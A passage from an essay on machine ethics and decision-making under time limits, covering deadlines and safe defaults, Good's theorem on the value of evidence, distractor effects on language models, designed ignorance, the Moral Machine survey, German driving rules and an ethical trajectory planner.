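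The third step doesn't follow from Turing's result. No single method can determine whether every program stops, but it is easy to prove that many particular programs do. Winfield's consequence engine tests about 30 actions and then finishes. A standard neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it also finishes. A language model can produce text indefinitely, but it has to stop if its designers limit the length of its answers. Passamonti says that the argument applies whatever kind of machine learning the designers use, but a machine can be certain to stop even if nobody can understand how it works.

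The problem also has a simple remedy, which is to give the machine a timer and a default action. If the drone has not decided within two seconds, separate software can abort the mission. Nobody then needs to predict whether the moral reasoning would ever finish. The example is frightening mainly because the drone's default is to bomb the target. If the default were to abort, an endless calculation would spare the civilians.

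Passamonti could reply that a machine that needs a timer to end its indecision hasn't made a moral decision, since the paper says that merely letting an earlier plan continue is not acting morally. That may be a fair point about whether the drone is a moral agent, but its designers have made a moral decision about what it should do when it is uncertain, and this matters more for the civilians. People would also fail the requirement to decide in every situation. Passamonti says that a human operator would always reach a new decision, but people sometimes freeze, and Lamport's argument applies to them too. He notes that two models of human reaction times predict that a choice can take arbitrarily long when the evidence is evenly balanced.

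Even a timer can't strictly guarantee a decision. The drone's answer might arrive at almost exactly the two-second deadline, and the circuit that checks whether it was in time would then have to make the kind of choice Lamport describes. But giving that circuit a few extra nanoseconds makes the risk negligible compared with that of a broken wire or failed battery.

A timer would not have helped Winfield's rescuer, which never missed its half-second deadline. It needed a reason to stick with its choice. Designers also have to find a default that is safe in the circumstances. Aborting a bombing is usually safe, but a car that stops by default may stop on a railway crossing. Pulling over can be dangerous too, as it was in the Cruise crash.

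The length of the timer matters too. Suppose the home robot would be wrong 20% of the time if it acted immediately, and each second of further calculation halves that rate. If a mistake does 100 units of harm and each second of delay does 4, the expected harm is:

| Seconds before acting | Chance of a mistake | Harm from mistakes | Harm from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
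| 1 | 10% | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |

The robot should act after two seconds. If each second of delay did only 1 unit of harm, it should act after four. No single delay is best for both a man who may be choking and a man who wants advice about his pills, so the robot has to judge how urgent a situation is before it knows exactly what is happening.

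## When less information helps a machine decide

A machine that decides too slowly might decide faster if its designers gave it less information. But in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner can always expect to do at least as well by looking at a piece of evidence before choosing, if getting and using the evidence takes no time or other resources.

### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) sets out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. You could work out his chances using only the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, or using everything you know about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both answers are correct, each relative to its own evidence. Ayer asked why you should then bet on the basis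 of the second. Good answered that you can expect to do better that way.

We can prove this for the home robot with two states and two actions. The man on the floor has either collapsed or not, and the robot can either call for help or leave him. As before, a missed collapse does 99 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people flagged by the robot's detector have collapsed. Before choosing, the robot can ask "Are you all right?" and listen for a reply, which we assume takes no time. 80% of the people who are fine reply, as do 10% of those who have collapsed. These numbers are invented.

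| | Collapsed | Not collapsed | Harm if the robot calls | Harm if it leaves them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 5 | 760 | 760 | 495 |
| No reply | 45 | 190 | 190 | 4,455 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 950 | 4,950 |

A robot that doesn't listen has to treat all 1,000 people the same way. Its better option is to call every time, which does 950 units of harm. A robot that listens can choose separately for each row. It leaves the people who reply, calls for those who don't, and does 495 + 190 = 685 units of harm.

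The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *h*(*a*, *e*) be the expected harm of action *a* when the evidence is *e*, multiplied by the chance of getting that evidence. Then:

Σₑ minₐ *h*(*a*, *e*) ≤ minₐ Σₑ *h*(*a*, *e*)

On the left, the robot picks the smaller figure in each row and adds them up, while on the right it adds up each column and picks the smaller total. The left side can't be larger, because a robot that listens can ignore the reply and use the same column in every row. The two sides are equal if a single action is best whatever the evidence. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz states the same fact in terms of benefits: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

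The theorem is about what a reasoner can expect, so evidence can still mislead a reasoner in a particular case. The listening robot leaves five collapsed people because they managed to reply, and a robot that always called would have got help for all of them. Listening is better overall only because it avoids 760 false alarms.

Good's reasoning also covers information a machine already has. He treated consulting one's own records as another observation, worth making as long as it takes negligible resources. This counts against the design of the Uber test car, whose software discarded its tracking history.

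Others had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and L. J. Savage in 1954. Torsell points to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a related argument in 1931. In one of her examples, a card lies face down, and the chance that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. Then you notice a mark on its back, and you know that only 1 in 5 of the marked cards is a face card. Both probabilities are correct, but a gambler who uses the second can expect to win more.

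### Where the theorem fails

Good's proof depends on several assumptions:

- The evidence is free, so looking at it takes no time, money or energy.
- The reasoner is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action.
- Looking doesn't change the situation or the value of any outcome.
- The reasoner has an exact probability for each possibility and maximises expected value.
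- Whoever decides whether to look is also the one who will act.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, so the robot's sensors don't have to be perfect. If a noisy microphone leaves the robot only 70% sure that the man replied, the robot should still listen, as long as it gives the sound the right weight.

Every real machine violates the first assumption, because processing information takes time. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody thinks you should deliberate for long before braking at a red light.

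Good's proof requires the reasoner to be certain that it will update correctly. Neth argues that even someone who always updates correctly shouldn't be certain of this, because they might, for example, have a stroke before the evidence arrives. Someone with enough doubt can rationally refuse free and relevant evidence.

Suppose a software fault might make the home robot treat silence as sleep. It would then leave the people who don't reply, and the harm in that row would rise from 190 to 4,455. Compared with calling without listening, listening reduces harm by 265 units when the software works and increases it by 4,000 when it doesn't. The robot should therefore call without listening if the chance of the fault is above 265 ÷ 4,265, or about 6%.

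Gathering information can also change the outcomes of a choice. Schwarz gives the example of a crime novel that you would enjoy more than a biography. If you read a summary of the plot first, you will know who did it, so you will choose the biography and enjoy it less than you would have enjoyed the novel unspoiled. In other cases people respond to what a machine can see. A pedestrian who knows that a self-driving car will detect her and brake may step out in front of it, whereas she would wait for a car that might not have seen her. The car would then stop more often because it could see better. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this case, though the extra stops are hardly a reason to make the car see less.

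The assumption about exact probabilities is more controversial. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* whether a theory of rational choice should ever allow someone to pay to avoid seeing free data. In a passage Neth quotes, they say they know of only one theory that never allows it, the standard one, in which a reasoner has a single set of exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe a conflict between two attractive views: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs or desires. A robot that puts the chance of a collapse "somewhere between 1% and 10%" could face this conflict, and so could an agent that uses several sets of weights, as Wang suggests.

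The last assumption matters most for designers. Neth mentions in a footnote that Good's argument doesn't work when you are deciding whether someone else should learn more before they choose, as Good noted in 1974. A designer is always in this position. Suppose the home robot's designer has read that many people say they are fine after a stroke, and thinks that 30 of the 50 collapsed people would reply. The robot still assumes that only 5 would, so it will leave everyone who replies. By the designer's estimate, this will do 30 × 99 + 190 = 3,160 units of harm, while a robot with no microphone would call every time and do 950.

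The designer has a good reason to disconnect the microphone, even though the robot reasons perfectly from its own figures. But changing the figure from 5 to 30 would be better, because the robot would then call whether or not the person replied, and it would keep its microphone for other purposes. Withholding a true fact that a machine will misinterpret makes sense mainly when nobody can correct the interpretation.

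### More inputs and less time

Lundgren argues that a machine with a deadline can make worse decisions because it has more inputs, whether it follows rules or weighs consequences.

Suppose a robot may lift someone only if the chance of a spinal injury is below 1%. It finds a man lying in a smoky room. Using only its camera, it would estimate the chance at 0.5% and lift him. If it also has his medical records, it might start with an old note about back pain, raise its estimate to 3%, and run out of time before reaching the scan that found nothing wrong. It would then leave him in the smoke, even though a few more seconds with the records would have given it a better estimate than the camera did.

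Weighing consequences can fail in the same way. A car choosing between braking and swerving may have to act after it has counted the people braking would endanger, but before it has counted those swerving would endanger. If it had tracked fewer objects, it might have finished both counts.

A small calculation shows how the best number of inputs depends on the deadline. The accuracy and timing figures are invented, a late decision counts as a failure, and the machine's chance of finishing in time doesn't depend on whether its answer is right.

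| Inputs | Accuracy if it finishes | Chance of finishing in time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 4 | 97% | 50% | 48.5% |

Two inputs are best. Hard cases probably take longer, so late decisions may not be correct as often as timely ones, but assuming that correctness and lateness are independent makes little difference here. The machine succeeds at least 85% of the time with two inputs, even if every late decision would have been correct, and at most 80% of the time with three, because it is then late 20% of the time.

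The assumption that every late decision is a failure matters much more. If the machine instead falls back on a default when time runs out, three inputs become better than two once the default is right in more than about 63% of those cases.

An even better design would process the inputs one at a time and keep its latest finished answer. It would get through all four inputs in 50% of cases, exactly three in 30%, two in 15% and one in 5%. Its chance of success would be 0.5 × 97% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.05 × 80%, or 94.5%, compared with 85.5% when the designers limited the machine to two inputs. The robot in the smoky room would have lifted the man if it had kept the estimate from its camera until it finished reading his records.

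So Lundgren's argument is strongest for machines that can't give a usable answer until they have processed everything, or that treat an unfinished calculation as finished. It is also strong where an extra input slows down all the others, for example because the inputs share a processor.

Lundgren considers the reply that choosing inputs is just an optimisation problem that engineers can solve. This would be difficult because they would need to know in advance how accuracy trades off against time in every situation the machine will meet. An input that is useless in one emergency may be essential in another. If the machine in the table had a minute to spare, it should use all four inputs. Even with perfect data on speed and accuracy, someone would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept for a quick answer, which is partly a moral question.

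### Irrelevant text and language models

Good's ideal reasoner loses nothing by reading irrelevant information, because it gives that information no weight, but irrelevant text can lower a language model's score for the right answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, asked models to complete the sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured each model's score for "Berlin", which the model uses to calculate how likely that word is to come next. In their example, putting "Germany's capital city is Berlin" before the sentence raised the score by 4.8, while putting the irrelevant statement "Computers are useful" there lowered it by 1.1.

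Kukreja and colleagues also tested restriction directly. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. The researchers found a few heads associated with the loss of support for the right answer, then blocked them from carrying information from the text before the question. Blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text across four tasks. The models kept most of the benefit of helpful text.

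A cruder intervention was less successful. The researchers replaced the output of every head in the middle layers with its output without the extra text. This recovered between 41% and 90% of the lost score but removed between 45% and 87% of the benefit of helpful text. It also required running the model a second time, without the text, to get the replacement values. The researchers used fairly small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and the much older GPT-2 XL, so the exact figures may not apply to today's best models.

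Some irrelevant material does far more damage than the rest. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find a numeric code among many distracting sentences. Codes with a different label, such as "backup code", did no harm. But when one of 50 distractors matched the correct sentence except for the number, accuracy fell by about a third. With two of these, it fell by about two thirds. A home robot that used a language model might therefore cope well with a shopping list in its notes but be misled by yesterday's entry, "found on living room floor, asleep".

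*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that a small proportion of misleading documents causes most of the drop in performance, and that adding more makes little difference. Filtering out some of them therefore recovers very little, and performance returns only once nearly all of them are gone. If the codes followed the same pattern, a filter that removed eight out of ten decoys would still leave accuracy about two thirds lower than it should be. The decoys a filter misses are also likely to be the ones that look most like the real thing.

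Misleading text can also slow a model down. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distractors became more similar to the question, reasoning models produced longer chains of reasoning and less accurate answers. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models apparently used the extra reasoning to check whether similar material was relevant. Under a deadline, such a model would be slower and more often wrong.

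*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant words in the input with whitespace, and performance often still fell as the input got longer. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on one task at any length, and Gemini did 8.6% better on a set of maths problems when the input was very long.

These experiments used questions with factual or mathematical answers, but Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested moral judgement. Their idea came from psychology experiments suggesting that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half short stories and half images, which were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question. For instance, a model might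 read about a foul smell and then choose whether to help a hit-and-run victim or ignore him.

Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, where the probability of choosing that action fell by more than 30% on average in cases with a clearly better option. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability for that model, so much of the fall probably came from simply having extra text. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by a little over 10% at most.

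Three of the four language models in the main tests were small, with three or four billion parameters. The distractors had no statistically significant effect on the fourth, GPT-4.1, when it judged other people's behaviour, so larger models may be much less susceptible. The researchers also made the models answer with a single letter when asked what to do, which gave them no chance to reason that the smell was irrelevant. Still, the results are a reason to keep a robot's description of an emergency short, especially if a small onboard model has to read it.

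### Fewer sensors, categories, people and cues

The simplest way to limit a machine's information is to leave out a sensor, which saves processing time on every decision. Lundgren adds that extra inputs tend to make a system larger and harder to interpret. With fewer inputs, engineers may find it easier to trace why a robot left someone on the floor. But leaving out a sensor is permanent. A robot without a microphone can't listen for a reply even when it has ten minutes to spare, so it is usually better to install the microphone and let the robot skip listening in an emergency.

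Coarser categories discard detail from sensor readings without removing any sensors. If a robot rates the danger to each of four people on a scale with ten levels, it may have to consider 10,000 combinations. With three levels, it has only 81. Good's theorem suggests that designers can safely merge categories when the same action is best for everything in the merged category. The home robot can treat "asleep" and "exercising" as one category because it should leave the man alone in both cases. If it merged "asleep" and "collapsed" into "lying down", it could not tell from the category whether he needed help.

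Merging can also create ties. Suppose one child is 1.2 metres from a hole and another is 1.9 metres away. A robot that measures the distances has a reason to go to the nearer child first, but if it records only "less than 2 metres", the two are equal. But coarse categories can stop a robot from responding to differences that don't matter. If the distances were 1.20 and 1.21 metres, the child who seemed closer could change several times a second because of small measurement errors.

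Limiting how many people the machine considers would remove the tie. With two robots in danger in each of 33 runs, Winfield's rescuer saved 22 out of 66. If it had been able to see only one robot in each run, it would presumably have saved that one every time, for a total of 33. That would be a large improvement, but the second robot would always have fallen into the hole. If the robots were people, somebody would have to justify a design that never tried to save the second person.

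Designers can instead limit the options or have the machine judge each one separately. At Stenseke's salad bar, judging separately would mean taking every ingredient you like. This needs only 30 judgements, but may combine ingredients that don't go together, such as pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes. A home robot that judged each emergency measure separately would also be fast, but it might unlock the front door for an ambulance without having called one.

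A machine can also stop searching as soon as it finds a decisive piece of evidence. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call methods like this fast and frugal. In one of them, take-the-best, you judge which of two cities has more people by checking one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stopping at the first that distinguishes them. You might ask first whether either city is the national capital, and then whether either has a team in the top football league.

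Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every cue, on 20 data sets. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data it had learned from, with 77% accuracy to take-the-best's 75%. On new data, take-the-best was more accurate, with 71% to regression's 68%, and it looked up an average of 2.4 cues compared with regression's 7.7. The usual explanation is overfitting. When regression learns from few examples, some of its weights reflect accidents in those examples, and a simpler rule is less sensitive to them.

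Take-the-best's wins over regression may be weaker evidence for ignoring information than they seem. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best is equivalent to a statistical method with an extremely strong prior assumption about how much each cue matters. When they weakened that assumption, so that the method gave less reliable cues a small weight instead of none, it did better in all their simulations. Regression had lost to take-the-best because it gave the weak cues too much weight, and the remedy is to give them less. If Parpart and her colleagues are right, the remaining argument for ignoring cues is that it saves time and effort.

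Stopping early is also risky when a cue that comes late in the order would have changed the decision. If the home robot first checks whether the man is in bed, and decides he needs no help if he is, it will never help him when he has a stroke there. The designers have to study all the cues beforehand to get the order right, so a rule that uses few cues at run time may still need a great deal of information at design time.

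### Cures that withhold nothing

Other remedies, such as committing to a choice or setting a deadline, leave the machine with all its information. Which remedy works best depends on the cause of the failure:

| Cause of failure | Effect of restricting information | Remedy that withholds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Too many inferences | Helps if the facts left out seldom matter | A deadline and a safe default |
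| Equal options | Helps only by hiding one; coarser categories can add ties | A random choice, made once |
| Repeated switching | Helps if it hides tiny differences | Commitment to the first choice |
| Options with no common scale | Hides the conflict | Asking someone, if there is time |
| Too many combinations | Helps if the remaining options are good ones | Keeping the best answer so far |
| Irrelevant input that shifts the answer | Helps if a filter can identify it | Training the machine to discount it |

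The wrong remedy can do harm. Commitment would not help a robot that has not made its first choice, and tossing a coin is a bad way for a machine to choose among more combinations than it can examine, since most of them may be terrible.

Restricting a machine's information is most misleading when two values have no common scale. If the old man asks the home robot not to tell his daughter about a fall, and the robot has no way to represent privacy, it will tell her at once. An observer would see no indecision, but the robot has decided without considering his privacy. It would be better for the robot to detect the conflict and ask him to reconsider, or to follow a default he had agreed to in advance.

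Commitment also makes a machine less responsive to new evidence. Suppose a rescuer switches only when the other person's danger is at least 3 points higher on a ten-point scale. It will ignore the small fluctuations that made Winfield's robot dither, but it will also carry on towards the first person when the second is in slightly more danger. If designers set the margin too high, the robot may keep going towards someone who has already walked away from the hole.

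Restricting the machine's input has the clearest advantage over these remedies when some of that input is misleading. A decoy may lead a language model to settle on a wrong answer well before its deadline, and neither a timer nor a coin toss will correct that. Better training might, but until it does, keeping the decoy out is safer.

### Is designed ignorance culpable?

Someone who avoids learning a fact can't always use ignorance as an excuse. In the 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, Holly Smith describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor didn't know this was dangerous but would have learned it by reading a recent medical journal. Smith distinguishes the earlier failure to learn, which she calls the benighting act, from the later act done in ignorance. It is hard to say whether the doctor is to blame for the blindness or only for not reading the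 journal.

When designers restrict a machine's information, they perform the benighting act and the machine performs the later one. The machine may do the right thing given its evidence, so any blame belongs to the designers. In one respect they also look worse than the doctor, because they deliberately kept the machine ignorant, while the doctor merely neglected to read something.

But choosing ignorance is not always wrong. A surgeon who turns off her phone before an operation knows that she may miss an urgent message, but her patients would want her to do it. The doctor's ignorance is blameworthy because reading the journal would have taken little effort and made the treatment safer. If an extra input would make a robot's decisions worse overall, its designers don't have the same reason to provide it.

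The deadline example shows what such a defence has to justify. In 1,000 emergencies, the machine with two inputs gives 95 wrong answers and is late 50 times, so it fails 145 people. With three inputs, it gives 40 wrong answers and is late 200 times, so it fails 240. The restriction prevents 95 failures overall, but it more than doubles the number of wrong answers. Some of the people given wrong answers would have been safe with the third input. If that input is a microphone, they may be people whose only sign of distress was a quiet call for help.

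Their families could reasonably ask why the robot could not hear them. "It saves more people on average" is a serious answer, but only if the designers had checked that it was true and had looked for a design that avoided the choice. In this example they should have found one, because a machine that keeps its latest finished answer would fail only 55 people. Lundgren similarly recommends that designers identify the technical options available, work out how much each would reduce privacy and transparency and how much time it would take, and compare several before choosing one. A company that left out the microphone to save money, and thought of the deadline argument only after an accident, would be much more like Smith's doctor.

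Ignorance can also let someone use machines to do harm. In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley works out how a murderer could use robots to poison someone, even though the First Law forbids them to injure people. The murderer would tell one robot to add a liquid to a glass of milk, saying that the liquid is harmless and that the milk will be poured away. A second robot, which knows nothing about the liquid, would then be told to serve the milk. Baley concludes that the First Law forbids a robot only from doing what it knows will harm a human being.

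Each robot acts rightly given its evidence, but together they kill a man. Connecting the two facts would help, for instance through a shared record where the second robot could see that someone had added an unknown liquid to that glass. Giving either robot better moral principles would not help. The second robot would have time to check the record, since checking takes only a moment and serving a glass of milk isn't urgent.

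The murderer's plan and the two-input robot both depend on a machine not knowing something, but the ignorance serves different people. The robot's designers could explain the restriction to the people it affects, who might well accept it in exchange for a faster rescue, whereas the murderer could not explain his restriction to the man with the milk.

Designers can also limit what a machine uses in an emergency without limiting what it records. If the home robot has two seconds to decide, it might ignore its microphone and still save the sound. Engineers could then review its wrong decisions and count how often a voice in the recording would have changed the decision. If they find many such cases and leave the robot as it is, they do so knowing what it misses.

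## Facts withheld for fairness and privacy

A microphone that helped the home robot recognise a stroke would also pick up the old man's quarrels with his daughter and his calls to the bank. He might refuse it even if processing the sound took no time and improved the robot's decisions, because he doesn't want the robot to have the information at all. In other cases, people object to how someone would use a fact. Examiners often mark anonymous scripts because a candidate is entitled to a mark for what she wrote, even though reading a name takes no time and a teacher who recognised it might predict the mark quite well.

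Neither objection conflicts with Good's theorem, which covers only the expected results of the decision that uses the information. Gathering a fact may harm people whom that decision doesn't affect, and a more accurate decision may still be unfair.

### The grandmother problem

In Lundgren's example from the debate over crashes, a self-driving car should have spared a grandmother but couldn't tell her apart from other adults. The obvious remedy is to give the car the missing fact, but this creates a difficulty that Lundgren calls "the grandma problem".

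The car can't reliably recognize a grandmother by looking for a person who appears to be female and old, because some grandmothers are 40 and many old women have no grandchildren. To do much better, it would need face recognition and a database showing who is related to whom. Every car could then identify the people it passed, and together the cars would form a system of mass surveillance. A government could use it to find out who had attended a demonstration. Passengers might accept this in exchange for a ride, but pedestrians get nothing in return and can't properly opt out, so asking for consent wouldn't solve the problem.

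Lundgren asks how much it matters whether a machine is at least 99% or only at least 80% sure of a fact. Suppose a country's cars face ten choices a year that depend on whether someone is a grandmother. If the cars are right 80% of the time from appearance and 99% of the time by looking people up in a database, the database corrects about two decisions a year, but the cars must identify everyone who walks down a street. Most people would probably reject that exchange, and they could do so without deciding whether grandmothers deserve priority, because a moral principle could be correct and still not be worth building a machine to follow.

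Limiting a machine to data that seems harmless doesn't guarantee privacy either. Lundgren cites research in which Facebook "likes" predicted people's politics, their sexuality and whether their parents had separated before they turned 21. A home robot that recorded only when the lights went on could reveal that the old man had started getting up five times a night, which might interest his doctor or an insurance company.

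Extra inputs also tend to make a system harder to interpret, since even 20 yes-or-no inputs can combine in over a million ways. Lundgren distinguishes between explainability and traceability, and people may lose either. The man's daughter wants explainability when she asks why the robot didn't call her. An engineer needs traceability to follow the decision from input to output and find the fault.

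This is only a rule of thumb. The robot needs a microphone to be able to say "he didn't answer when I spoke to him", which is a better explanation than a score for his posture. Transparency can also sacrifice too much accuracy. Lundgren mentions Alex London's argument that putting explanations ahead of accuracy in medicine can leave patients with undiagnosed diseases.

### Forty million answers

Privacy and transparency are reasons to withhold a fact even if it matters morally. Whether facts such as age and gender should matter in a crash is a separate question. The best-known attempt to find out what people think about it is the Moral Machine, the online survey that Héder criticised. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results.

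The website presented accidents in sessions of 13. In each, a car would kill one group or another depending on whether it swerved, and the visitor chose which outcome was better. The groups had between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. The researchers varied nine factors:

- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
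- their age
- their gender
- their fitness
- their social status
- whether pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

"The Moral Machine experiment" collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Varying several factors at once made it possible to estimate statistically how much each one affected people's choices.

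People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, which means people spared the young about three times out of four. People had weaker preferences for sparing women, athletes and executives.

Some of these answers may reflect the societies people live in. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors favored characters of high social status more strongly. The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. The researchers accept that it was unrealistic to assume complete certainty about who was a child or an adult.

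### A third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine was bad at detecting a preference for equality because it made people choose between victims. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to say whom cars should save. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% chose women. The other group could also answer that cars should treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

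In another study, 993 Americans chose between two kinds of car. One based its decisions on facts such as how many people were in danger and whether it would have to swerve. The other also used age, gender and status. The first kind got 89.9% of the votes.

The two results for gender are compatible. If two victims differ only in gender, someone who thinks gender should hardly matter may still use it to break the tie. A survey that offers no other way to answer will record a strong preference for women. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a survey forced people to choose between black and white victims. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want cars to discriminate by race.

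Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), answered that Bigman and Gray's question was itself biased, because the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third option could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

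The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each factor and could set it to the middle to show that the factor shouldn't count. A clear preference for saving the young remained, but the preference for high status disappeared. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced its final position. That can't fully explain the result on age, though, because the status sliders started in the same way and their most common final position was still the middle.

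Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat them equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and it can save her only by swerving into a man. If the car ignores gender and stays on course, it is impartial, but the two people don't have equal chances, as they would if it tossed a coin. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the third option, "treat them equally", with one of three rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants liked staying on course best.

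The share of people who wanted cars to ignore a feature depended on what the third option was:

| Third option | Ignore gender | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide who lives and dies without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule, such as staying on course | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The three rows come from different samples, and the last sample is small, so wording may not explain all of the decline. But people wanted cars to ignore gender under every wording, whereas the majority view on age reversed between wordings. Designers who want to follow public opinion therefore have a fairly clear answer about gender, but these results don't tell them what to do about age.

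Most people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to save the larger group, even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, thinks the supplementary figures for the second study show the opposite, with 81.6% in favour of equal treatment. This is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's statement that only the question about law-breaking changed substantially between the two studies.

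### The German rule

In 2017 a German government ethics commission published guidelines for automated driving. The ninth prohibits cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age when an accident is unavoidable. It leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues note that the ban conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young, and they predict a backlash when a car first sacrifices children.

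The guidelines were only recommendations, but Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving made this part of them law. According to Hölzer, a car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm and must put human life first. If it can't avoid harming one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

R157, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, also limits what a car may do in an emergency. The car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, and it must not hit anyone else or force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, concludes that cars should brake by default.

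Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. If so, the German ban has little effect for now, because it forbids cars to use facts they don't have. The ban will matter more as their perception improves.

### A planner that ignores age and gender

A car that ignores personal features still has to decide how much room to give each person on the road. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that does this without using age or gender. At each moment it goes through four steps:

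1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk for anyone drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available level. Normally the cost includes risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
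4. It follows the cheapest path, then starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate harm, the software first calculates how much the collision would change a person's speed. It divides the other party's mass by the combined mass, then multiplies the result by the speed at which the two meet. If a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kilograms at 40 kilometres per hour, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 38 kilometres per hour and the car's by about 2. A formula fitted to American crash records then estimates harm from the change in speed and the area of impact. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

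The software then has to distribute the risk. Suppose an empty self-driving car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. The figures are invented:

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Pass close to the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 1% × 0.6 = 0.006 |
| Average risk | 0.0050 | 0.0055 |
| Difference between the two risks | 0.010 | 0.001 |
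| Worst possible harm | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Passing close to the cyclist gives the lower average risk and the less serious worst case, but the cyclist bears all the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues think no single principle is enough, so the software adds up penalties for average risk, inequality and worst possible harm. Its choice here would depend on how much weight the designers gave each one. The vehicle could also stay behind the cyclist, and it would have to if both ways of overtaking exceeded the maximum acceptable risk.

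A fourth principle, responsibility, makes the software less impartial than it first seems. If someone breaks a traffic rule and so helps cause the danger, the software gives less weight to part of that person's risk, though never to all of it. The woman who died in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk, so her safety might have counted for less than that of a pedestrian on one. People disagree about whether this is fair. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 53.1% wanted cars to spare law-abiding people over law-breakers. A child who runs into the road after a ball may be too young to be responsible for breaking a rule, but the software can't make an exception for her if it has no information about her age.

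Geisslinger and colleagues tested the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios, but the collision probabilities covered only uncertainty about where other road users would go, not the risk that the car would misclassify or fail to detect them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user, instead of only the car's own.

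### Facts that return through other data

Removing a fact from a machine's inputs may not remove the fact's influence. Geisslinger's software ignores age but uses mass, and a pedestrian who weighs 25 kilograms is almost certainly a child. The effect is tiny here, since a collision that changes an adult's speed by about 38 kilometres per hour would change a child's by about 39. In criminal sentencing, the effect can be much larger.

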